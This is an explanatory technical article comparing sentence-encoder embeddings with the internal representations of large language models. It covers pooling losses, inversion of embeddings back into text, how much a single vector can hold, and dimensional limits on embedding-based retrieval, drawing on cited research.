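# Whether critiques of sentence embeddings apply to large language models' internal representations

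## What "embedding" means in sentence encoders and in large language models

An embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a piece of text. Programs cannot do arithmetic on words, so they do it on vectors, and training adjusts those vectors until useful relations between texts correspond to distances and directions. In search systems, "embedding" usually refers to the output of a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole text, whether one line or a long contract, into a single vector called a sentence embedding. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions, so a search for "myocardial infarction" can find passages about heart attacks. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, also works on vectors throughout, but it generates text one small piece at a time and keeps many vectors for every text it processes.

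Critics often say that sentence embeddings blur detail, miss negation and ignore word order. Many people extend these criticisms to language models because those models also "use embeddings", but this may be right for only some of the weaknesses. A weakness caused by a particular step, such as averaging, carries over only if a language model performs that step, while one that comes from the nature of vectors in general is much harder to avoid. Whether a criticism applies therefore depends on which vector the critic means and what the system does with it.

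### One sentence on its way through a language model

A hospital might give its employees this rule: "Staff must not share a record with a relative unless the patient agrees." Deleting "not" or swapping "staff" and "patient" changes what the rule means but not its topic.

A language model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama 3 models have a fixed vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. The words in the hospital rule are all common, so we can count one token for each word and one for the full stop, which makes fourteen.

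For each token, the model looks up an input embedding, a learned row in a large table. In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each row has 4,096 numbers. The lookup ignores context, so "record" gets the same row here as it would in a sentence about sprinting or vinyl, and the two occurrences of "a" get identical rows. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) with no layers after this lookup. Such a model can predict the next token only from the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack".

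Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. At each token position the model holds a running sum, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, and every layer adds two things to it:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

*LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes each layer's update as an addition to the token's current state. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) expands this into a sum, so that the final state at a position is the input embedding plus everything the layers have added. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the running sum after that layer. Because layers add and do not overwrite, whatever one layer contributes stays in the sum until another layer removes it.

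The feed-forward output depends only on the vector at its own position, so attention is what moves information between positions. From each hidden state, the model computes three kinds of shorter vectors: queries, keys and values. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. The state at "record" therefore starts as the bare row for "record" and can gain, layer by layer, the information that somebody shares the record and that they must not. It cannot include the exception, "unless the patient agrees", because that comes later in the sentence and attention in this type of language model only runs backwards. The states from "unless" onwards can include the exception along with information from the earlier words.

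To generate the next token, the model multiplies the last-token state (the hidden state at the final position after the last layer) by another learned matrix to get a score for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The model also keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, at every layer, in memory as the key-value cache. It therefore retains much more than the last-token state, a single vector of 4,096 numbers that people understandably take for its summary of everything that came before.

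Suppose a user now asks, "May a nurse tell the patient's brother?" At each layer, the model computes new queries for each token of the question and matches them against the stored keys of the rule's fourteen tokens, including "not" and "unless". In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) explains from a hardware perspective that the model writes each token's entry once and rereads the whole cache at every later step.

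### The same model as a sentence encoder

Many of the strongest sentence encoders are now built from language models, which makes the two easier to compare than they used to be. In *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B*, Babakhin, Osmulski and colleagues (2025) started with the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. They let every token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, added a pooling step that averages the hidden states of all tokens after the last layer, and retrained all the weights on 16.1 million pairs of queries and documents.

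The hospital rule passes through 32 layers as before and comes out as fourteen vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The vector at "share" can now reflect the patient's consent, which it could not in the language model. The system then averages the fourteen vectors into one and discards the originals. The encoder processes the question about the brother separately and produces another vector. The system compares the question with the rule using only a single number, the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

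Another common design, used in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), keeps causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. It appends an end-of-text token to the input and uses the last-layer state at that token as the embedding of the whole text. A survey, *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), explains that with causal attention, only the final token can attend to the complete text. Using one token's vector and dropping the rest is also pooling, with all the weight on that token.

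The encoders that Zhang, Li and colleagues compare have output sizes of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. The model that NVIDIA (2026) released in July 2026 still produces 4,096, for inputs of up to 32,768 tokens. It uses as many numbers to represent the hospital rule as a text more than two thousand times as long.

### Which of these people call "embedding"

Nearly all the vectors inside a large language model are called embeddings. The rows of the lookup table are, and so are hidden states in much of the literature. Elhage and colleagues avoid the term for hidden states because part of the residual stream at one position often holds information about other tokens, which the word does not suggest. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), which describes a small sentence encoder, uses "token embeddings" for the last layer's output at each position and "embedding" for their average, within the same paragraph. The last-token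 state is called an embedding when someone uses it to represent a text, as in the Qwen3 design. Keys and values are rarely called embeddings, though Zhang, Wang and colleagues build a sentence embedding by averaging value vectors over tokens and layers.

Because "embedding" can mean either a sentence encoder's pooled vector or a language model's hidden states, readers can mistakenly apply a finding about one to the other. For example, "embeddings lose negation" may be a measured fact about the pooled vectors of a certain encoder, but the claim that a language model's hidden states lose negation needs different evidence.

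### How much each system keeps

Singh gives a formula for how many numbers the cache holds per token: two (for keys and values) times the number of layers, times the number of key-value heads, times the width of a head. A head is one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, and 32 attention heads that share a model width of 4,096, so each head is 128 wide. That makes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per token. A text of 1,000 tokens, a little over a page of English, leaves about 65.5 million numbers in the cache. The sentence encoder made from the same model keeps 4,096 numbers for the same text, so the cache is 16,000 times as large.

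Llama's figure does not apply to every model. Singh lists the dimensions of several others, and *Minima-KV* (2026) gives those of Qwen3.6-27B. Only 16 of that model's 64 layers cache keys and values for each token. The other 48 keep a state of fixed size, however long the text.

| Model | What it keeps | Numbers per token | Numbers for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B (sentence encoder) | one pooled vector | none | 4,096 |
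| Qwen3.6-27B | keys and values in 16 layers, plus a fixed-size state | 32,768 | 32.8 million, plus the fixed-size state |
| DeepSeek-V2 | one compressed vector of 576 numbers in each of 60 layers | 34,560 | 34.6 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | keys and values in 32 layers | 65,536 | 65.5 million |
| Llama-3-70B | keys and values in 80 layers | 163,840 | 163.8 million |
| Llama-2-13B | keys and values in 40 layers, with 40 heads each | 409,600 | 409.6 million |

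The last column does not measure information. Llama-2-13B stores six times as many numbers about a page as Llama-3.1-8B, but it does not understand the page six times as well. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that keys and values can be computed exactly from the residual stream, so caching them saves time but adds no information. They checked this on six models of up to 4 billion parameters. For one of them, Gemma 3-4B, they replaced 136 kilobytes of keys and values per token with a single 5-kilobyte residual vector, recomputed the rest when needed, and got the same output tokens. (In layers where attention covers only a sliding window, computing the keys also requires the token's position within the window.) *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026), which proposes storing caches as long-term memory for personal assistants, treats the text itself as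 the record and the cache as a way to avoid reading it again.

Picking one token out of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so 1,000 tokens contain at most about 17,000 bits. The Llama cache for that text takes up more than a billion bits at 16 bits per number, so nearly all of them must be redundant. Even the single sentence embedding has 65,536 bits at the same precision, almost four times what an exact copy of the text would need. A sentence embedding therefore has enough raw capacity to preserve the whole text, but training may not put the details there, and the next step in the system may not be able to extract them. The cache has an advantage because it stores information separately for each token and layer, in the form that attention uses directly.

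### The criticisms

Six complaints come up again and again. The hospital rule can illustrate each of them.

- Lost detail. The vector of a forty-page privacy policy may register that the text is about patient records and lose the clause about relatives. The survey of text embeddings warns that one token's vector may fail to capture the nuances of longer and more complex texts.
- Lost negation. "Staff must share a record with a relative" gets nearly the same vector as the rule that forbids it. Here the charge already extends to language models: Zhou and colleagues test it on Llama-3.1-8B and five others, with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a".
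- Lost word order. "Patient must not share a record with a relative unless the staff agrees" contains the same words as the original and gives the power of consent to the wrong party.
- Too few distinguishable combinations. With vectors of a given width, there are limits to which sets of documents a query can place at the top of a ranking together. If one question calls for the rule on relatives plus the rule on minors, and another calls for the rule on relatives plus the rule on the police, some such pairings may be out of reach for every possible query vector.
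- Misleading similarity scores. A high cosine may reflect shared topic, style or length and say nothing about whether two texts agree.
- Limits of linear storage. A vector that has to hold more features (properties of the text such as "is a prohibition" or "mentions a relative") than it has dimensions must let them overlap, an arrangement called superposition, and a simple weighted sum of the coordinates then picks up interference from the others.

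These complaints are about outcomes, and the same outcome can have several causes. An encoder might miss the "not" because averaging diluted its effect, or because training never rewarded attention to it. The two explanations have quite different implications for language models.

### Five places where a loss can arise

Pooling, which combines many vectors into one, is the most visible candidate. Under plain averaging, the state at "not" supplies one fourteenth of the result however much depends on it, although by the last layer other states may also carry traces of the negation. *NV-Embed* (2024) adds a trained layer before the average to reduce the dilution of key phrases, which helped on most tasks. Using the end token alone has its own bias. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites work in which the resulting vector depends heavily on what comes near the end of the text. For the hospital rule, that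 would favour "the patient agrees" over "must not share".

A search system computes its document vectors in advance, often months before a query arrives. In the encoder by Babakhin and colleagues, the query carries an instruction that describes the task but the document does not, so the rule gets the same vector whether the eventual question concerns brothers, nurses or the definition of a record. Kfir and Kfir make a related distinction between memory systems that lose content when they write a summary and those that lose it later, when they select what to read. In the second case the original still exists, so a better selection could recover the missing part. A language model also computes the keys and values of the rule before it reads the question, but it determines which of them to use, and in what proportions, only afterwards.

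The embeddings are then compared using a single score. In NVIDIA's own example, a question about avoiding pollen scores 0.80 against a passage on pollen and 0.11 against a passage on eczema, which is all a search engine needs. But one number cannot show in what respect two texts are alike, and the rule and its opposite are alike in most respects. A model can also produce a single score without pooling. Zhang, Li and colleagues released rerankers alongside their encoders. These models read the query and the document in one context, so attention can relate the two texts token by token before the model derives a relevance score from the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no".

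The training objective decides which differences between texts are worth encoding at all. Sentence encoders mostly learn by contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart. For a query with one matching document and several wrong ones, Babakhin and colleagues minimise

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the cosine between the query and the matching document, each s⁻ is the cosine with a wrong one, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss falls when the right document outscores the wrong ones, and nothing else counts. In this case there was one wrong document per query in the first stage of training and four in the second. If wrong documents seldom differ from the right one by a mere "not", there is little pressure to keep a rule and its negation apart.

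A language model is trained instead to predict the next token. *ReverseEOL* (2026) describes the last-token state of an unmodified language model as biased towards that prediction and away from the meaning of the input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one about a merger that ends with the CEO saying the deal was "done", and one about an operation that ends with the surgeon saying the procedure was "done". Just before the last word, the likely continuations are much the same, so the model's states may lie close together even though the sentences have little in common. This argument concerns only what the training objective permits at that position, not the states at "merger" or "surgeon".

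The last candidate is the vector format itself. Hidden states, keys, values and sentence embeddings all have a fixed number of coordinates, whether or not the system pools anything. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a channel with limited bandwidth. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions, and halfway through a 50-layer model, the units in the preceding layers outnumber the dimensions by about a hundred to one, so they must share the space. How much of a problem this is depends on how many features are active at once and on how later layers read them, including whether a linear probe (a weighted sum of the coordinates) can recover each one, as the linear representation hypothesis holds.

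## Pooling many token vectors into one

A sentence encoder finishes with a step that has no counterpart in an ordinary language model: it reduces the hidden states of all the tokens to a single vector. Write h₁, …, hₙ for the hidden states of an n-token text after the last layer. Mean pooling computes the sentence embedding e as

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

and last-token pooling computes it as

e = hₙ

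Which of the two works better depends on where the model has put the information. *ReverseEOL* tested both on unmodified language models, using a prompt that limits the answer to one word, and last-token pooling did better on both benchmarks. According to the paper, this is because the prompt gets the model to condense the meaning of the text into the final position.

### What an average can erase

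Vectors with two coordinates are enough to show the problem. Suppose one text has the token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and another has (0, 0) and (2, 0). Their averages are

((1, 1) + (1, −1)) / 2 = (1, 0)

((0, 0) + (2, 0)) / 2 = (1, 0)

Once the system discards the token vectors, no later calculation can distinguish these texts. Last-token pooling would separate them, since (1, −1) differs from (2, 0), but it would give either text the same embedding as any other text that ends in the same vector.

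Real encoders leave far more room for different token vectors to share an average. For the hospital rule, the encoder built from Llama-3.1-8B reduces fourteen vectors, or 57,344 numbers, to a single vector of 4,096. Changes to the fourteen vectors that sum to zero leave the average unchanged, and such changes have 53,248 independent directions. The algebra does not show whether real texts ever differ in only those ways, because a text cannot produce arbitrary token vectors and training can push different texts towards different averages.

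*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) puts the general limit as an inequality. If Y is the author of a text, H the full set of its token vectors and h̄ their average, then

I(Y; h̄) ≤ I(Y; H)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Averaging can never add information about the author. It may also lose none, because the inequality allows the two sides to be equal. The paper argues that real losses do occur, and gives as an example two passages that use the same function words ("the", "of", "but") in different orders, which it calls indistinguishable under mean pooling. That is true only of vectors that ignore context.

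### When averaging loses word order

Ignoring capitalization, swapping "staff" and "patient" in the hospital rule leaves the same fourteen input embeddings in a different order. A sum does not depend on order, so the two sentences have identical averages. The averages still match if a fixed vector is added for each position, because the same position vectors enter both sums.

When token vectors depend on context, their average can change with word order. Let "staff" be (1, 0) and "patient" be (0, 1), and ignore the other words. Without context, both orders average to (0.5, 0.5). Now let each token add half of the preceding token's vector to its own, as a crude stand-in for attention. "Staff … patient" then gives (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), which average to (0.75, 0.5), while "patient … staff" gives (0, 1) and (1, 0.5), which average to (0.5, 0.75). The pooling step still ignores word order, but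 it receives different vectors, so the example of the function words fails for a transformer. This calculation doesn't show whether a trained encoder makes the difference large enough to be useful.

Doubts about representing a sentence as a single vector predate today's encoders. Computer scientist Raymond Mooney told a 2014 workshop on semantic parsing (translating sentences into logical formulas or similar notation) that you can't cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector, with an expletive before both "sentence" and "vector". ACL's *Workshop Program* (2014) dates the talk to 26 June.

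In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) computed sentence embeddings with a range of encoders, then trained a small classifier on 100,000 of these vectors to predict one property at a time. The properties included which of 1,000 words the sentence contained, the tense of the main verb, and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The simplest embedding was an average of context-free word vectors. The others in the table come from one kind of recurrent network, which reads the sentence in both directions and then pools by taking the largest value in each coordinate.

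| Embedding | Word content | Tense | Swapped neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of context-free word vectors | 91.6% | 89.1% | 50.8% |
| Recurrent network, random weights | 88.8% | 89.2% | 70.6% |
| Same network, trained to reproduce its input | 17.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Same network, trained to translate into French | 58.3% | 89.5% | 73.7% |
| Same network, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 87.3% | 86.7% | 65.1% |

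At detecting swapped neighbouring words, the plain average scored about the 50% expected from guessing, while people scored 98%. An untrained network reached 70.6%, so some information about word order survives pooling even when context is mixed at random. The pooling method also mattered, since a similar untrained network that kept only its last state scored 49.8%.

The plain average could have reached its high score on tense without encoding which verb was the main one, because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. This redundancy doesn't help with the hospital rule, which contains only one "not".

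In the word-content column, the same architecture with the same pooling scored 17.5% after one kind of training and 87.3% after another, so pooling cannot explain the gap. Conneau and colleagues suspect that even the network that scored 17.5% stored the words, but in a form that their classifier could not easily read.

### How often averages collide in current encoders

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often the problem in the two-coordinate example arises in transformers. For a pair of texts, they compare the averages of the token vectors and also the covariances, which describe how far and in which directions the vectors spread around their average. Pooling does the most harm when the averages are close and the spreads are different, hence their measure:

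collapse = (1 − d_mean) × d_covariance

Every text is first rescaled so that its average has length 1. The term d_mean is the squared distance between the two averages, divided by 4, and d_covariance is the Bures–Wasserstein distance between the two covariances, also scaled to run from 0 to 1. In the example above, the averages coincide, so d_mean is 0. One text spreads only vertically and the other only horizontally, so d_covariance is 0.5, and the collapse is 0.5.

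The study drew 1,000 texts at random from Wikipedia and compared all 499,500 pairs. The starting models are general-purpose transformers such as Google's BERT, which learned by filling in missing words. The encoders are the same models after contrastive training.

| Starting model | Average collapse | After contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE 0.193, E5-base 0.029, GTE-base 0.018 |
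| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM-L12-v2 0.313, E5-small 0.099, GTE-small 0.055 |
| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet-base-v2 0.100 |
| nomic-bert-2048 | 0.139 | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 0.122 |

Seven of the eight encoders improved on their starting model, but the eighth, the popular all-MiniLM-L12-v2, got worse. Across all twelve models, those with less collapse tended to score higher on a standard benchmark of 41 embedding tasks (a rank correlation of −0.678). The sample is small, and its largest model has 137 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the encoder made from Llama.

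Hara and colleagues attribute the improvement to contrastive training, which they say gathers each text's token vectors closely around their average. The loss depends on the individual tokens only through that average, so a property that helps to tell texts apart has more effect if every token carries it. In both BERT and GTE-base, attention tends to draw a text's vectors together. The models differ mainly in how much of the earlier spread remains in the running sum to which attention adds its output, and in the last layer of GTE-base almost none does. Hara and colleagues prove, for a simplified layer, that token vectors can concentrate under conditions like these, and that concentration reduces the collapse. They do not explain why contrastive training produces these conditions.

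Low collapse does not mean that the embedding has kept the detail. If the spread in the example is ten times smaller, one text has (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the other has (0.9, 0) and (1.1, 0). The measure drops from 0.5 to 0.005, but the averages are still identical, so pooling still erases the only difference between the texts. The measure is also not designed to detect detail lost before pooling. If all fourteen vectors of the hospital rule are nearly equal, averaging them does little damage, but together they hold little more than one of them does. The layers may already have dropped the clause about consent.

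Part of what an encoder loses may already be missing from its token vectors, because it is trained to produce vectors that average well. Next-token prediction involves no average over the text, so it doesn't train a model to do this. We therefore can't infer what a language model's hidden states contain from an encoder's token vectors, even when one model began as a copy of the other. The study covers only text embeddings and leaves generation to later work.

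### Recovering the text from its embedding

A more direct test of what a sentence embedding retains is to try to reconstruct the text from it. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a system for this called Vec2Text. One model generates an initial guess at the text from the vector. The system then embeds the guess, and a second model generates a correction from the guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors. The system repeats the embedding and correction steps for up to fifty rounds.

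The encoder GTR-base represents a passage as a single vector of 768 numbers. When 32-token Wikipedia passages were reconstructed from their vectors, the first guess was never exactly right, but fifty rounds of revision, with a search over several candidates in each, recovered 92% of them exactly. For most of these short passages, the vector therefore held enough information about wording and word order to identify the exact text.

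The system recovered longer texts less reliably. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens exactly, but only 8.0% of those of about 81 tokens. Many of the longer reconstructions had most of the right words, and their embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the target. Even the first guesses averaged 0.95, although fewer than 1% were exact. Longer texts with different wording can therefore have embeddings that point in almost the same direction.

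*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results and the sensitivity to length. The attack also recovered some password-like strings, which have hardly any meaning for an encoder to capture, so the vectors must also preserve some spelling. Rounding the coordinates to 8 bits made the text harder to recover but barely affected search. In the original study, adding a little random noise reduced search quality by 2% and cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. The vector evidently holds much of the exact wording in small differences between coordinates that search hardly uses.

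Newer encoders leak text too. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained Vec2Text for two commercial encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization, Vec2Text recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For GTR-base, the figures were 14.8% and 11.1%. These results do not contradict the earlier 92%, because the attack was limited to five rounds of correction and did not search over candidates. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may explain the higher rate for health questions. If so, the attacking model supplies part of the text from its own knowledge of English, and the recovery rate does not measure only what the vector contains. A failed recovery also does not show that the vector lacks the information, since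 a better attack might have succeeded.

Other attacks need less preparation. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, recover a text's key content, though not necessarily its wording, without training a new model for each encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two methods that use a linear map to translate between vectors from the attacker's encoder and the victim's. ALGEN (2025) fits the map from a few leaked vectors, and Zero2Text (2026) fits it during the attack while a language model proposes candidate sentences.

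### How much one vector can hold

An encoder computes its vector in a single pass and may use the available space badly. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, asked how much a vector can hold if one is willing to search for it. They froze a language model, put one trainable vector in front of a text in place of an input embedding, and adjusted that vector until the model predicted the text from it. Each text needed its own search. For a vector of d numbers with b bits each and a vocabulary of V tokens, the longest arbitrary text that could fit is

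L ≤ d × b / log₂ V

For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 4,096 × 16 / 16.97, or about 3,860 tokens. The longest texts the model reproduced with at least 99% accuracy had 1,568 tokens for passages from books and 792 for random words. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by a similar amount in both cases, about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words, which is around 7% of the 65,536 bits it occupies. The more predictable a text is to the model, the longer it can be and still fit in the vector. Methods that compute such vectors with an encoder typically store at most about ten tokens per vector without loss, so they leave most of the capacity unused.

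Mooney's objection is therefore wrong about capacity, but it has held up better as a claim about meaning. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) found vectors from which the same Llama model reproduced every text they tried, including texts from collections that averaged up to about 240 tokens per text. Without further training, however, they could not get the model to do anything with the stored text except repeat it.

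Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 1,568-token result in *Progressive Cramming*. Its 99% accuracy came from a test in which the model sees the correct preceding tokens at every step. When the model had to continue from its own output, average accuracy fell to about 40%, because the few errors tended to fall on the first or second token and led to errors in the rest of the output. They fixed this by adding one token at a time and moving on only when the reconstruction was perfect. This method still reconstructed 1,438 tokens on average.

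But the repaired vectors hurt the model's performance. On a multiple-choice test of picking the most plausible continuation of a passage, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62% with the passage alone and 41% with the passage plus a vector from which it could reproduce that passage perfectly. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little damage. Blocking attention to the vector in the first several layers restored normal performance on the multiple-choice test. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model into reciting the text but does not represent its meaning in a form the model can use. They also found that searches with different settings produced nearly perpendicular vectors for the same text, so a search engine that compared them by cosine would treat them as unrelated.

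### Mixing without discarding

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) extends the criticism of mean pooling to encoders that use the final state of a special token as the embedding. This token attends to the whole text, and attention computes a weighted average, so the paper argues that texts of several sentences get diluted under both methods. The argument treats the token vectors themselves as the values that attention combines and leaves out the feed-forward layers and multiple heads. It therefore describes a tendency and does not establish a limit on what the final state can contain.

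If the argument holds for encoders, it also applies to language models, which compute such weighted averages at every position in every layer. But while an encoder replaces the token vectors with the average, a language model adds the average to the running sum at one position and keeps the cached entries for "not" and "unless", so it can use them again for every word of its answer.

An ordinary language model does not pool the whole text into one stored vector and discard the rest, so it cannot lose information in that way. Some models, such as Qwen3.6-27B, depart partly from this design, and some systems deliberately compress their context into a few vectors.

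## Comparing texts by a single score

A search system usually compares two pooled vectors by a single score, their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. If both vectors have length 1, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them.

The system returns the k documents whose stored vectors have the largest dot products with the query vector. Searching billions of documents is feasible because the encoder has to process only the query at search time, as Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*.

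When vectors have too few coordinates, such a ranking cannot put certain pairs of texts in the top two together. Suppose a hospital has four rules, on relatives, minors, the police and researchers, and the encoder places them in that order around a circle, as vectors of length 1 with two coordinates. The two rules with the highest scores are the two at the smallest angles to the query vector. These are always neighbours on the circle, so no query can return the rules on relatives and the police as the top two. A third coordinate solves the problem because the rules can then sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, where every pair shares an edge, and a query that points at the middle of an edge returns the two rules at its ends.

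### How many dimensions all the combinations need

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, turned this kind of observation into a general bound. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University, consider n documents with vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. They require that for every set of k documents, some query vector of length 1 scores each document in the set at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The number γ is the margin. Then

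d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The first version of the paper, from August 2025, argued from a quantity called sign rank. The proof below comes from the later version and works by packing spheres.

Take two different sets, S and T, and let a and b be their query vectors. Because the sets differ but have the same size, some document x is in S but not in T, and some document y is in T but not in S. Query a scores x at least 2γ above y, and query b does the opposite:

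a · (x − y) ≥ 2γ

b · (y − x) ≥ 2γ

Adding these gives

(a − b) · (x − y) ≥ 4γ

A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, and x − y has length at most 2 because x and y have length 1. So a − b has length at least 2γ, which means that the query vectors of any two sets are at least 2γ apart. We can therefore put a ball of radius γ around every query vector without any overlap, and all these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin. In d dimensions, volume grows with the dth power of the radius, so

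C(n, k) × γᵈ ≤ (1 + γ)ᵈ

Dividing by γᵈ and taking logarithms gives the bound.

A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, and the natural logarithm of 500 billion is 26.9. With γ = 0.1, the denominator is log 11, or 2.40. Dividing gives 11.2, so an encoder needs at least 12 dimensions to retrieve every pair. The bound rises to 425 dimensions for sets of 100 documents and 3,296 for sets of 1,000, which is close to the 4,096 of the largest encoders in common use.

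### How much of this is geometry

This result depends on the margin. Without it, 2k dimensions are enough for any number of documents, as Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*. For pairs, their construction gives document number t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). The query vector for documents 2 and 4 consists of the coefficients, without the constant, of the polynomial −(t − 2)²(t − 4)², which is 0 at t = 2 and t = 4 and negative everywhere else. The dot product then ranks documents 2 and 4 first, with documents 1, 3 and 5 behind by 9, 1 and 9. The same method works for any pair out of a million documents. Sign rank also depends only on k here, so the argument in the first version of the paper by Weller and colleagues was correct but did not show why a bigger collection should need more dimensions.

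However, if we space a million documents evenly between t = 0 and t = 1 to keep the coordinates small, a wrong document can score as little as 10⁻²⁴ below the right ones, and rounding to 16 bits would erase that difference. In practice, there needs to be some margin between the scores of right and wrong documents.

In the conference version of their paper, Wang and colleagues show that the margin between the scores of right and wrong documents in a large collection cannot exceed about 1/√k, where k is the number of documents in each set, however many dimensions the vectors have. For sets of 100 documents, that limit is 0.1. The lower bound of 425 dimensions assumes a margin of 0.2, which is therefore impossible. With a margin of 0.1, the formula gives 335.

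Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, showed that k log(n/k) dimensions are necessary and sufficient, up to a constant factor, for the best possible margin. Because of the logarithm, going from a million documents to a trillion only about doubles the requirement when k is small. This helps explain why encoders with around a thousand dimensions work on enormous collections.

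Weller and colleagues also ran an experiment without an encoder. They adjusted the document and query vectors directly, using gradient descent on a contrastive loss, to get each query to rank its own pair of documents first. They added documents until the method failed, which happened at about 10 documents with 4 dimensions, about 47 with 12 and about 626 with 45. A cubic curve through these points, extended to 4,096 dimensions, gives a limit of 250 million documents. They present this as a best case, since a real encoder's vectors cannot be adjusted so freely.

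The breaking points depend heavily on the loss function. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results with the same loss. With a sigmoid loss, which treats each pairing of a query and a document as a separate yes-or-no question, about 5 dimensions were enough almost regardless of the number of documents. Weller and colleagues had suggested, in response to earlier work of this kind, that their own loss needs more dimensions because it is meant to maximize the margin. But in the newer experiment, the sigmoid loss also produced wider margins. Wang and colleagues fixed each query vector at the average of its documents, which leaves far fewer numbers to adjust, and the dimension they needed still grew only logarithmically. The cubic curve therefore reflects one training method more than it reflects what vectors can represent.

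A search engine may not need to return every combination of documents. QUEST, a test collection of 325,000 documents with 20 relevant ones per query, allows about 10⁹² different answer sets and uses 3,357 queries. Weller and colleagues reply that users can link almost any documents with an "or", as in QUEST's query for novels from 1849 or by George Sand, and that test collections have few queries mainly because relevance judgments are expensive. They seem right about what users could ask, but their reply doesn't show how many of those sets anyone will want, and the bound doesn't cover encoders that get most of them right.

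### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test actual encoders. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things an invented person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza and sports cars, and each of its 1,000 queries is a question like "who likes apples?". Exactly two documents are correct answers to each query. All the correct answers come from a group of 46 documents, which form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair in the group. A small version of the dataset contains only these 46 documents.

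The table gives recall, the share of relevant documents that a system returns. Recall@100 considers the top 100 results and recall@2 only the top two.

| System | What it stores per document | Recall@100, 50,000 documents | Recall@2, 46 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | one vector of 4,096 numbers | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM | one vector of 4,096 numbers | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embedding | one vector of 3,072 numbers | 10.0% | 33.7% |
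| E5-Mistral | one vector of 4,096 numbers | 8.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | one vector of 4,096 numbers | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | weighted word counts | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reads the documents with the queries | not tested | 100% |

The last row is the most direct comparison available between a sentence encoder and a language model, because both were tested on the same 46 documents, 1,000 queries and answer key. Weller and colleagues put all the documents and queries into one prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right people for every query. It still had the text of each person's list of likes in its context when it processed the queries. Google's encoder from the Gemini family had to turn each list into 3,072 numbers before it received any query, and it found about a third of the answers.

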